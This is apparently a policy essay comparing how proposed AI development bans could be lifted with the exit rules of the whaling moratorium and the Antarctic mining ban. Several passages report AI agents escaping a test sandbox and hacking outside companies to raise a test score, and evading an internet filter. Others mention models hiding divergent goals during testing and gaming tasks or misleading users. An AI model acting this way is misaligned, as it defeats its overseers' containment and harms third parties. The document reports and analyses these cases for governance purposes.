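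The waiting period ends automatically unless the agency extends it, so if the agency deadlocked, the model could go into use on day 61 or day 91 whatever its tests had shown. Similarly, a company may proceed with training if the regulator does nothing. In Plan A, the expert-level cap stays until somebody removes it. Amodei's version makes it easier to keep developing useful systems but gives less protection if the regulator hesitates.

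OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should make a safety case, an argument that the training run is safe, before frontier training begins. Because the finished model could not yet be tested, the safety case would have to rely on evidence from smaller models, the security of the facility and plans for stopping the run if something went wrong. The proposal's effect also depends on who can reject the safety case. If the company accepts its own, the proposal adds paperwork and perhaps some useful thinking, but nobody outside the company can prevent the run.

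Thezvi raised the same question about Amodei's mandatory risk assessments, asking who audits them and who decides whether they are good enough. He suspected that a determined company could satisfy any reporting rule on paper. He also questioned Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, because Amodei had not explained how the company would find this out in time.

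### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

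On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that prepares models for release, for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). It kept its largest planned frontier run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI made both restart decisions. METR had published an investigation of the July attack two days before the frontier run resumed, but no outside body is reported to have had a say in the decision to resume it.

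The next pause followed within a month. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said by 25 September that it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

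OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This condition has no date, so the pause does not expire automatically. But OpenAI also did not specify the safeguards or give outsiders a vote. It could meet the condition after a week or a year, and because the decision depends on the company's own confidence, critics would find it hard to show that it had resumed too early.

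Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Here too the company chose what to stop and for how long, and it reported no outside approval.

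Anthropic then postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported it as part of Amodei's wider case for slowing down. Smaller research projects continue. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company will wait longer if it judges in January that its security and safety improvements are insufficient.

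That test is more specific than OpenAI's because the delay has two stated purposes, protecting the model's weights better and improving alignment, but Anthropic still judges whether it has achieved them. METR's staff might see some of the same evidence and could publish a disagreement, which no outsider at OpenAI was in a position to do in August, but they could not stop the training run from starting. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could also drop the delay without breaking a promise.

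A company that pauses alone falls behind competitors that continue, which gives it a reason to keep the pause short and the test for ending it vague. The same reasoning leads Amodei to ask for binding rules like those in aviation and medicine, since one careless company could endanger the public.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Plan A and Amodei's third step would both depend on the United States and China. In September, President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, had reported in July that China was building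 a rival governance body and betting on open-source models. China would have little reason to let an American body approve its training runs if it expected to lead its own.

Even so, after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement called the dialogue simply an AI dialogue. Axios expected the next exchange by November.

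The dialogue does not appear to have produced any body with authority over the pace of development. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei welcomed a hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, and mentioned nothing stronger. A hotline lets one government tell the other that its AI agents have escaped, but it gives neither the right to inspect the other's data centres or object to a training run. A body with such authority would first need the verification measures that IFP wants the dialogue to prepare, because neither government could approve the other's next step without knowing what its last step was.

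## Exit rules in two treaties in force: whaling and Antarctic mining

None of the AI drafts is in force, so nobody knows how their exit procedures would work. Governments have more experience with two other bans that came with written rules for changing them. Under a 1946 convention, the catch limit for commercial whaling has been zero since the 1985/86 season, and governments have argued and voted over that ban for forty years. The 1991 Madrid Protocol bans mining in Antarctica, and the main procedure for lifting that ban does not open until 2048.

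### Zero catches and a review by 1990

The International Whaling Commission has one member from each government that has joined. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting decides most questions, according to the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy of the treaty, *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946). Changing the Schedule, an annex containing the binding rules on which whales people may catch, takes three-quarters of those voting.

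In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero. This was one vote more than the required three-quarters of votes cast. The new paragraph 10(e), in the Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, sets the limits at zero for the first seasons "and thereafter", to be kept under review on "the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, the Commission was to assess the effect on whale stocks and "consider modification" of the ban.

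That paragraph and the voting rule specify more than most of the AI drafts do. The zero catch limits stay in force until the Commission, acting on scientific advice, votes by a three-quarters majority to change them. But the paragraph does not specify how many whales would be enough to lift the limits. It sets a 1990 deadline for an assessment but no consequence for missing it.

Any member can opt out of a change to the Schedule, including the whaling ban, by objecting within 90 days, or later if the period is extended. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018), though Japan later withdrew its objection. Iceland did not object at first, but it left the Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a retroactive objection and resumed whaling in 2006.

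Each government can also exempt its own nationals for research, on terms it chooses. Japan used this exemption to continue whaling in the Antarctic. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010, and in 2014 the court ruled that the research programme's scientific aims did not justify the number of whales killed. Japan announced a new Antarctic programme the following year.

### The scientists finish and the ban stays

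The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating how many whales hunters can safely take from a given stock, according to the Commission's history, *The 'moratorium'*. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* (1993) reported that the method would ban hunting of any population below 54% of its original size and set quotas that let populations climb above 70%. The committee's roughly 100 members backed the method unanimously.

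At its 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the Commission declined to adopt the method. Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired the committee, resigned the post and told the newspaper the reasons were political and "nothing to do with science". He also pointed out that adopting the method would not have committed anyone to ending the ban. Governments would still have had to debate whether whalers could kill humanely and who would check their catches.

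The Commission accepted the method a year later. Its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) says the work completes "the main scientific component" of a future system for managing whaling. The resolution bars use of the method until the whole system is in the Schedule, and it confirms that nothing in it authorises whaling contrary to the ban.

The largest missing part was inspection. The Commission had just learned that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. A safe quota protects whales only if whalers keep to it, so inspection was a reasonable second condition.

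Governments then negotiated over the inspection scheme for twelve years. They disagreed about how many international observers to put on ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who should pay. In 2004 the Commission's chairman proposed a package that would have ended the zero catch limits on a fixed day and, for perhaps five years, allowed commercial whaling only in national waters. Some governments objected to any link between adopting the scheme and lifting the ban. A government that opposed all commercial whaling had little reason to settle the details, because each one settled removed an argument for keeping the ban. In 2006 the working group reported an impasse, and the Commission planned no further formal work on the scheme for the coming year.

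| Vote | For | Against | Three-quarters of votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982: set catch limits at zero | 25 | 7 | 24 | Ban adopted |
| 2005: Japan's scheme, which would have lifted the ban | 23 | 29 | 39 | Rejected |
| 2006: declare the ban "no longer necessary" | 33 | 32 | 49 | Passed as a resolution, ban unchanged |

The last figures come from Herro, in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*. A resolution needs only a simple majority but cannot change the Schedule, so the ban continued even though more than half the voting governments had declared it unnecessary. Ending it would have taken 16 more votes. In 2018 a simple majority passed the opposite resolution, affirming the moratorium, which also left the catch limits unchanged.

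### The whaling states' complaint and the answer to it

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) argued that the Commission had ignored one of the convention's two aims, the "orderly development of the whaling industry", which sits alongside whale conservation. It said scientific evidence showed that some stocks were abundant, but governments interested only in protection had refused every practical step. It added that the Commission had never properly considered changing the ban, though it was legally obliged to do so by 1990.

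Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, supports the complaint with delegates' statements from before the vote. Spain called the measure a "temporary interruption". In 1981 the British delegation said it wanted "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", and that members might consider lifting it if somebody showed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that some whaling was safe and that satisfactory killing methods existed. The 2023 pause letter on AI used the same standard of proof. Morishita worked at a Japanese fisheries institute and later chaired the Commission, so he is making one side's case, but paragraph 10(e) reads like a pause.

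The opponents answered on scientific as well as ethical grounds. Days after Hammond resigned, Taylor asked in a letter to the newspaper, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, whether adopting the procedure would not have been "just as much a political act" as rejecting it. He wrote that the committee's confidence came from its own computer simulations and that outside scientists found the method almost impenetrable. He feared that the procedure could reduce minke whales, the one species still abundant, to unacceptable levels.

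Many governments also oppose whaling for reasons that have nothing to do with whale numbers. Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission* (2026), from the British environment ministry, quotes a minister who calls commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel". Britain had raised a related concern in 1979, when it asked for better killing methods. But paragraph 10(e) mentions only scientific advice and whale stocks, so a whaling government could meet every condition in the text and still face an objection it doesn't cover.

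The opponents have the stronger position on the wording. They promised to "consider" a change, and the Commission has voted on several. The convention requires changes to the Schedule to rest on scientific findings, but this requirement does not apply to a refusal to change it, so no finding can compel a vote to lift the ban. Japan's complaint is fairer as a point about good faith, because governments accepted the ban as a temporary response to poor data and it remained after the data improved.

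The committee had certified that hunters could take a certain number of whales without depleting a stock, but the governments were voting on whether commercial whaling should resume at all and who would police it. The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges would similarly separate scientific advice from political decisions, so scientists could certify a method of control while governments still objected to who would own the system.

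### Japan leaves with the method

In September 2018 the Commission rejected Japan's last proposal, which would have allowed commercial whaling only of stocks that the Scientific Committee found healthy. Japan announced its withdrawal on 26 December. Under the convention, a government that gives notice by 1 January can leave on 30 June of that year. On 1 July 2019 Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

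In the *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020), Japan promised to hunt only minke, Bryde's and sei whales, which the Scientific Committee had assessed as abundant, and to calculate catch limits with the Revised Management Procedure. The Commission has no vote on these limits, but by Japan's account they now follow the method that the Commission accepted in 1994 and never put into use.

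The ban remained in force after Japan left. At the Commission's meeting in Hobart, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, but it was withdrawn on the last day, 2 October 2026, as Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports. The three-quarters rule also blocked opponents of whaling, whose proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

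If all 89 members voted, lifting the ban would take 67 votes, so 23 members could keep it by voting against. Restoring the ban would also take 67 votes, so 23 governments that favoured whaling could prevent its return.

### The Antarctic mining ban before and after 2048

Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol prohibits all activities relating to Antarctic mineral resources except scientific research. *Introducing the Protocol*, by the conservation coalition ASOC, explains that the ban has no end date and that 2048, sometimes mistaken for its expiry date, is when a party can first ask for a review.

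The power to change the ban lies mainly with the Consultative Parties, which *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* defines as the states entitled to send representatives to the treaty's regular meetings. There were 26 when governments adopted the Protocol in 1991. They can amend the ban at any time by unanimous agreement. From 2048, 50 years after the Protocol took effect, any one of them can also call a review conference, which can adopt changes without unanimity.

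Article 25 gives the rules for that conference, and the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty* and the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* describe parts of the article. Lifting the mining ban this way would require three things.

1. A majority of the parties must adopt the change, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. That means at least 20 of them, so seven can block it.
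2. A binding legal regime for mining must exist, with an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. It must also protect the legal position of the states that claim territory in Antarctica and of those that reject the claims.
3. Three-quarters of the Consultative Parties must ratify the change, including all 26 of the original ones.

The Australian page describes the first step as requiring a majority of only the Consultative Parties, but the treaty text requires "a majority of the Parties", which also includes states with no vote at the regular meetings.

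Ratification is the hardest step because each of the 26 must ratify. One of them that is outvoted at the conference can still block the change by not ratifying it. The requirement that three-quarters of the Consultative Parties ratify adds no further condition unless there are more than 34 of them, because the 26 make up at least three-quarters of any total up to 34.

The second step resembles the inspection scheme in the whaling case, but here the treaty itself contains the requirement. A review conference that proposes to lift the ban must include the mining regime in its proposal. Governments would have to agree on who judges mining, and how, before anyone could mine. They completed a mining convention for this purpose in 1988, but Australia and France refused to join it and it never took effect.

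The Protocol contains no scientific test for whether mining is safe. Its drafters left that test to the future regime, so they did not have to predict in 1991 what engineers would know in 2048.

### Leaving when an agreed change stalls

A draft from April 1991 would have required every Consultative Party to agree to any change. The United States insisted on a right to withdraw. Under the final text, if an amendment has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later.

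Suppose a conference adopted a mining regime in 2049 and one of the 26 refused to ratify it. From 2052 the other states could give notice of withdrawal, and the first withdrawals could take effect by 2054. Those states would then be bound by neither the ban nor the new regime, which would never have taken effect, so a single state's refusal could lead to mining with no Protocol rules. Knowing this, the reluctant state might prefer to ratify. A government that wanted to mine without rules could vote for a careful regime and hope that some state would refuse to ratify it, but the regime would first need the support of 20 of the original 26.

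A state can use this exit only after a conference has agreed on a change. Withdrawal under the MIRI draft has no such condition, and the draft's review conferences have no power over the ban.

### Research on exit and duration clauses

Legal scholar Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) found that withdrawals are not rare, with roughly 1,500 from multilateral treaties since 1945. He argues that an exit clause works as insurance, so governments may join more readily and accept stricter obligations if they know they can leave. But a government can also use the threat of leaving to get the rules changed. Long notice periods and a duty to give reasons discourage such threats.

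In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), political scientist Barbara Koremenos used a random sample of agreements to test her explanation of how long governments choose to bind themselves. She found that they are more likely to set a time limit when they are unsure how the benefits will be distributed. A limit lets them renegotiate once they have learned more. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had a first term of 25 years, fits this pattern.

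By that reasoning, an AI treaty should have a fixed term, since few agreements would involve more uncertainty. But a ban on superintelligence is useful only while it stays in force, and a fixed term would make it easier to end if a vote to lift it otherwise had to meet a strict voting rule. The whaling negotiators compromised by setting a review date but no expiry date. This kept the ban in place but left the whaling states with nothing to enforce when the review disappointed them.

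### How far the comparison holds

Whales can be counted, if imperfectly, so if a quota turned out to be too high, later surveys would show the stock falling and the method would cut the quota. Morishita cites the Commission's estimate that humpbacks have increased by about 10% a year in a number of areas, a rate that doubles a population in a little over seven years. Recovery is not guaranteed, and Antarctic blue whales are still scarce, but regulators would usually have time to notice a mistake. Governments could also reverse a mistake on mining by reimposing the ban and closing the mines, although an oil spill would take much longer to clear.

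The AI proposals cannot safely rely on either assumption. Scientists can survey whales, but they have no equivalent way to measure whether people can control a system more capable than any they have tested. A vote to restore the ban might also come too late to recall such a system.

Withdrawal from an AI ban would also do more harm than withdrawal from the whaling ban. The whaling ban has survived Norway's objection, Iceland's return on its own terms and Japan's departure because one country's whaling leaves protected stocks elsewhere largely unaffected. A ban on superintelligence might not survive a single such exception, since one country's system could endanger every other country. Keeping an AI ban in place after its conditions had been met would also cause greater losses than the whaling ban has. Few countries wanted to hunt whales, but nearly all would want the medical and economic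 benefits of safe AI, so more governments would have a reason to leave.

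## One request to lift the ban, put to every proposed body

Under the whaling and Antarctic treaties, a lawyer can work out in advance what would happen if a government asked to end the ban. The table shows how far this is possible for eleven AI proposals. "Clause" marks an answer fixed in text that would bind governments, including Forethought's plain-English draft treaty. "Commentary" marks an answer given only in the drafters' explanations, or in a plan, essay or letter without binding clauses. "Absent" means the proposal leaves the question open.

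| Proposal | Who decides | Who advises | Evidence required | Decision rule | Default | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Absent | Absent | Commentary: "sufficiently safe" systems | Absent | Commentary: building stops | Absent |
| Forethought's AGI project | Clause: member states | Clause: experts, only on whether AGI exists | Clause: a scaling policy, contents open | Clause: majority, or two-thirds for major decisions | Clause: no release without a vote | Commentary: founders' kill switches |
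| Miotti's treaty | Clause: a future agency | Clause: yearly conference | Clause: "compelling evidence" | Absent | Clause: ban stays | Clause: agency may lower the cap again |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Commentary: AI safety institutes | Commentary: accredited auditors | Commentary: audits, perhaps safety cases | Absent | Commentary: two sentences conflict | Commentary: later audits can pause work |
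| Protocol on AI Safety (Framework Convention) | Commentary: council | Commentary: commission and agency | Commentary: risk below a set level | Absent | Commentary: ban stays | Commentary: commission may revise its estimate |
| *A Narrow Path*, summary | Absent | Absent | Commentary: a science of intelligence, safe-by-design engineering | Absent | Commentary: ban stays, for 20 years or more | Absent |
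| MIRI draft | Clause: United States and China | Clause: technical body | Commentary: four suggested conditions | Clause: consensus | Clause: ban stays | Clause: consensus again |
| PauseAI's 2024 proposal | Commentary: a new agency | Absent | Commentary: guaranteed safety | Absent | Commentary: no training | Absent |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Absent | Absent | Commentary: scientific consensus and public buy-in | Absent | Commentary: ban stays | Absent |
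| Plan A, in summaries and interviews | Commentary: governments | Commentary: outside researchers | Commentary: verified alignment | Absent | Commentary: pause continues | Commentary: new data centres destroyed |
| Amodei's proposed law | Commentary: a regulator | Commentary: licensed testers | Commentary: test results | Absent | Commentary: waiting period expires | Commentary: regulator may block use |

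All eleven proposals address evidence in some way, but only two have a decision rule. Forethought's project has one because its members are shareholders who expect to vote, and the MIRI draft has one because two rival governments want protection from each other. Most of the others describe what should be true before a ban ends, but not how anyone would decide whether it is.

Miotti's treaty has a clause on the evidence needed to lift the ban but no voting rule, while the MIRI draft sets a voting rule and leaves the evidence to its commentary.

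### Nine assessors agree and China objects

Suppose an American developer asks to train and release a general AI system that the ban forbids. Ten appointed assessors examine the developer's safety evidence, and nine accept it. The tenth thinks the system may have hidden its faults during testing. China objects to the request.

The tenth assessor's worry is reasonable. In Rodriguez and Cox's interview, Daniel Kokotajlo warns of "hidden failures", in which an AI knows its goals differ from its makers' and hides this until it no longer needs to. Nine favourable test reports would look the same whether or not the system was hiding something.

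Under MAGIC, only the consortium could legally train the system, so it would have to be the developer. Hausenloy and colleagues provide for neither assessors nor a vote of member states, so the staff could treat nine out of ten as proof and go ahead. But in *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil expect the same consortium to allow innovation only once "world leaders and AI experts have determined" that it is safe and beneficial. If all the major leaders have to agree, China's refusal would stop the request.

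In Forethought's weighted-vote project, the United States could approve the training with its 52% of the votes. Release would need two-thirds of the votes and probably the support of six of the nine founders. Even if China had bought all the equity on sale to later investors, the other members would have 77% of the votes, enough to outvote it if they voted together. The assessors would have a say only if the project's scaling policy gave them one.

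Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, national safety institutes would assess the evidence, so the doubter would presumably be China's institute. The American institute would be among the nine that accepted the evidence, and the American government, which would have to enforce any pause, would probably see no reason to order one. Scholefield and colleagues want institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but they do not specify whether nine out of ten is enough.

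The summary of *A Narrow Path* doesn't assign anyone to receive the request. While the ban rested on national laws, an American regulator would decide on the request, and China could respond only with diplomacy or pressure. Once the plan's international institutions existed, one of them might take part in the decision.

The request fails under the MIRI draft. China could refuse to amend the agreement and could veto a higher training limit or an exemption, without having to answer the nine assessors. The outcome would be unclear only if both governments wanted to go ahead, because the agreement might not allow them to.

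Agreement among nine of the ten assessors might count as the "broad scientific consensus" in the Statement on Superintelligence if the ten fairly represented the world's researchers, so the choice of assessors would matter more than their votes. The developer would still have to show public buy-in. The Statement does not give anyone the authority to decide whether either condition is met or to rule on China's objection.

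Plan A would not create a single global regulator. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could verify what they were doing. Under that arrangement, the American government could approve the system while China watched. Another account has the two governments regulating development jointly, in which case China could block approval. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a commenter doubted that other democracies would have much influence in its consortium, because China would object to the possibility of being outvoted.

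The question could be easier to settle under a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. The project would have to present an affirmative safety case at formal checkpoints before moving to the next stage. If the board decided by majority, nine votes would be enough. China would have no vote, since the board's power would come from American law.

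### The same request under the whaling and Antarctic rules

Under the whaling rules, scientists advise and governments decide, so the ten assessors would have no vote. Lifting the ban would take three-quarters of the governments voting, so in a treaty with 89 members China would need 22 allies to block it if everyone voted. China could also lodge an objection within 90 days, but this would exempt only China from the change, leaving its own companies under the old limit while the American developer went ahead. Objecting helps a government that wants to keep whaling, but it would do very little for one that fears another country's superintelligence.

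A request approved by nine assessors could also still fail under those rules. In 1993, a method for setting whale quotas was not adopted even though scientists had unanimously endorsed it.

The Antarctic rules would block the request before 2048, assuming that China was one of the states whose agreement the treaty requires. After 2048, a conference could adopt the change over China's objection, but only together with a legal regime for deciding which systems were acceptable. China could then refuse to ratify, but that would delay the United States by only about five years, after which it could withdraw and license the system without any common rules.

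### How the answer depends on the objector

Some of these results would change if the objection came from Britain.

| Rules | Can China stop the request? | Can Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Only if its leaders' agreement is required | Only if its leaders' agreement is required |
| Forethought's AGI project | No | Not alone, but any four of the nine founders probably could |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Unclear | Unclear |
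| *A Narrow Path*, while laws are national | No | No |
| MIRI draft | Yes | No, if the United States and China agree |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No procedure | No procedure |
| Plan A | Unclear | Unclear |
| Whaling rules | Not alone | Not alone |
| Antarctic rules until 2048 | Yes | Yes |

Of the AI proposals, the MIRI draft makes a ban hardest to lift when China objects, but it is one of the more permissive when Britain does. A country outside the draft's Executive Council would be better protected by a rule like the Antarctic one, which gives every listed state the same power to refuse.

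A risk measurement could also decide the request. The Protocol on AI Safety relies on the most conservative reasonable estimate, so the system could stay banned if nine assessors put its risk below the limit and one put it above. That one assessor might then have more influence than China. In MAGIC, the builders judge their own evidence, so a lone dissenter could easily lose the argument within the consortium.

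Measurements are better suited to starting a restriction than to ending one. In *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the pause begins by default when AI systems have enough general ability that people could safely hand the work over to them if the systems were aligned, and it ends with the hand-off. An evaluator can estimate ability from test results, but judging alignment means finding out how a system would behave when nobody could stop it. The harder judgement therefore comes at the end of the pause, after which AI systems would make many of the judgements themselves.

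### More detail on enforcement than on ending

The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days after the agreement takes effect to gather every chip cluster above the size limit into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which they must update at least every 90 days. They must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A government accused of breaking the rules must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues also suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

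An appendix describes how to find hidden chips through sales records, satellite images, unusual electricity use and other clues, while the conditions for lifting the ban take up one short paragraph.

The articles do contain a working exit procedure on a small scale. If monitoring of a permitted training run reveals worrying abilities, the technical body can pause the run until it "deems it safe" to proceed. The clause specifies who decides and by what test, and the run stays paused until the body acts. The articles could have used the same structure for the whole ban, with a higher voting requirement and a fuller standard of evidence.

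The MIRI team also recommend steps that governments could take now, such as setting up hotlines and tracking chips. One is to fund research on "trigger points for implementation" of safety measures, but they do not mention research on trigger points for removing such measures.

The wider literature shows the same imbalance. Scholefield and colleagues' review discusses five processes that underpin the proposals: building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verification and incentives. Ending a restriction is not one of them, though the review does discuss how often regulators should revise thresholds, citing Heim and Koessler, who argue for revisions as often as every couple of months.

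Kokotajlo's account of Plan A is also most precise about enforcement. He and his co-authors estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents the joint regulatory regime as the part on which the whole plan depends.

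Drafters have good reason to begin with enforcement, because governments are unlikely to sign a ban they cannot check, and a ban that nobody obeys does not need an exit procedure. But drafters are also asking governments to give up something valuable for an unknown period, and a finance minister might reasonably want to know how that period ends before agreeing to it.

### Why drafters leave the exit open

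The best reason for leaving a lifting condition vague is that nobody knows what safe superintelligence would look like. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". Anyone writing a test today would therefore be unable to tell whether it was a good one. Scher and colleagues add that their list of problems to solve before superintelligence could change as people learn more.

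Kokotajlo expects several changes in how AI works on the way to superintelligence, and thinks developers may have to stop and redo their work more than once. A test designed for today's language models might be meaningless for a system built another way. A treaty that made such a test permanent could approve dangerous systems that passed it, or forbid safe ones because it no longer applied to them.

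Drafters also defer to negotiators. The MIRI team decline to take a "preemptive stand" on which countries would join the Executive Council and leave that to the governments involved. This is sensible, because powerful states would rewrite the terms anyway, but it is a weaker excuse for omitting the exit altogether. The team admit that the numbers in their articles are guesses, included to help the text "feel more concrete". A guess at an exit clause would have helped in the same way, by giving negotiators something to criticize and improve.

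A published test might also be easy to game. If developers know exactly which results will lift a ban, they can train a system to produce them. Scher and colleagues point out that current models already exploit unintended solutions to their tasks and mislead users, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. Companies could lobby over the wording of the test years before anyone was ready to take it, and governments eager for AI's benefits might treat the first apparent pass as permission to build.

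A treaty could reduce this problem by specifying who appoints the assessors and how many must agree, while letting the assessors change their tests and keep some of them secret. The assessors would still have to explain their reasons to the governments voting on the request, or the governments would be trusting them blindly.

Scientific uncertainty and the risk of gaming are both reasons not to specify the required evidence in advance, but neither is a reason to leave out the judge, the voting rule or the default. Yet nearly all the drafters chose to write about the evidence.

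### What an open exit costs

Hausenloy and colleagues describe MAGIC's aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". A government deciding whether to join would have that promise, but no clause to rely on if MAGIC never lifted the ban. People who expect a temporary ban to become permanent have good reason to oppose it from the start, or to prepare secretly for its collapse.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the greater the chance that somebody would secretly build superintelligence. The arms race might then resume in worse political conditions. Even supporters of a long ban therefore have reason to offer governments a believable way out before governments look for their own.

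Plan A permits an indefinite pause if researchers have not solved alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short if people did all the research themselves, and hopes that trustworthy AI systems could finish it in a few years. An honest exit procedure would state that a refusal to lift the ban could last a long time. It could also require the certifying body to publish its reasons for refusing and set a date to reconsider them.

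If the agreement collapses, the ban ends without a vote. Kokotajlo fears that if countries kept building data centres during a slowdown, they could then restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If developers could use the extra chips efficiently, a training run that took 100 days before the agreement would take ten days, or one. Plan A would therefore aim to destroy the new machines if the agreement collapsed.

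*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to let the United States and China disable each other's data centres. Each could control kill switches in the other's centres. Or the United States could build its new centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's machines without killing anyone or starting a world war. This would reassure each government that the other could not gain by leaving the agreement. But it would not help them decide whether a system was safe while the agreement held, and a government could threaten to use the switches to win an argument about safety.

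Kokotajlo expects the two governments to coordinate continually instead of relying on one big treaty. He compares Plan A with the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who did not trust each other coordinated constantly. On this view, hundreds of people in frequent contact would settle most questions as they arose, so a detailed exit clause would matter less. The analogy is limited because the wartime allies had a common enemy and could all see when it had surrendered, while governments under an AI agreement might never agree that the danger was over.

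The most practical problem with deciding later who can certify a solution is the time it takes. *The Scramble* imagines a president learning about the danger AI poses and discovering that some companies have no good plan for slowing down. It notes that treaties usually take many years to put into operation and require hundreds of technical experts on both sides. If governments wait until scientists solve the problem before they choose a certifier, those long negotiations will happen when the pressure to go ahead is greatest. The whaling governments left their inspection scheme until the scientists had finished, and never agreed on one.

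Delay itself may also be dangerous. Under the *Distillation* roadmap, the pause would use up most of the leading developers' head start, but some must be left over so that AI systems can proceed safely after the hand-off. If the leaders are 24 months ahead and keep six in reserve, they have 18 months for the pause, and a year spent deciding who may end it would use two-thirds of that.

### Fixing the procedure and leaving the test open

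A middle course would have the treaty itself name the certifying body, its voting rule and the default, and require a second vote before a decision to lift took full effect. The evidence would go into a separate document that the parties could update as the science changed. Scholefield and colleagues report that the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas recommend something similar for AI agreements in general, with a framework convention that lists its future protocols at the outset and sets timetables for negotiating them.

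However, a timetable needs a consequence for missing it, which the whaling commission's review date lacked. Under an AI treaty, a provisional exit protocol could take effect if governments failed to agree on one within, say, five years. The ban would stay in place, and lifting it would require a high majority. Governments would then have a draft to improve, and neither side could win by refusing to negotiate.

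The weakness of this approach is that it gives lasting power to whoever is strong at the start. The Antarctic treaty still reserves special rights for the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. An exit procedure drafted today would probably favour the United States and China, even if other countries were most affected in 2045. Leaving the procedure open would let those countries bargain later, but they might have to do so after the United States or China had already decided to build.
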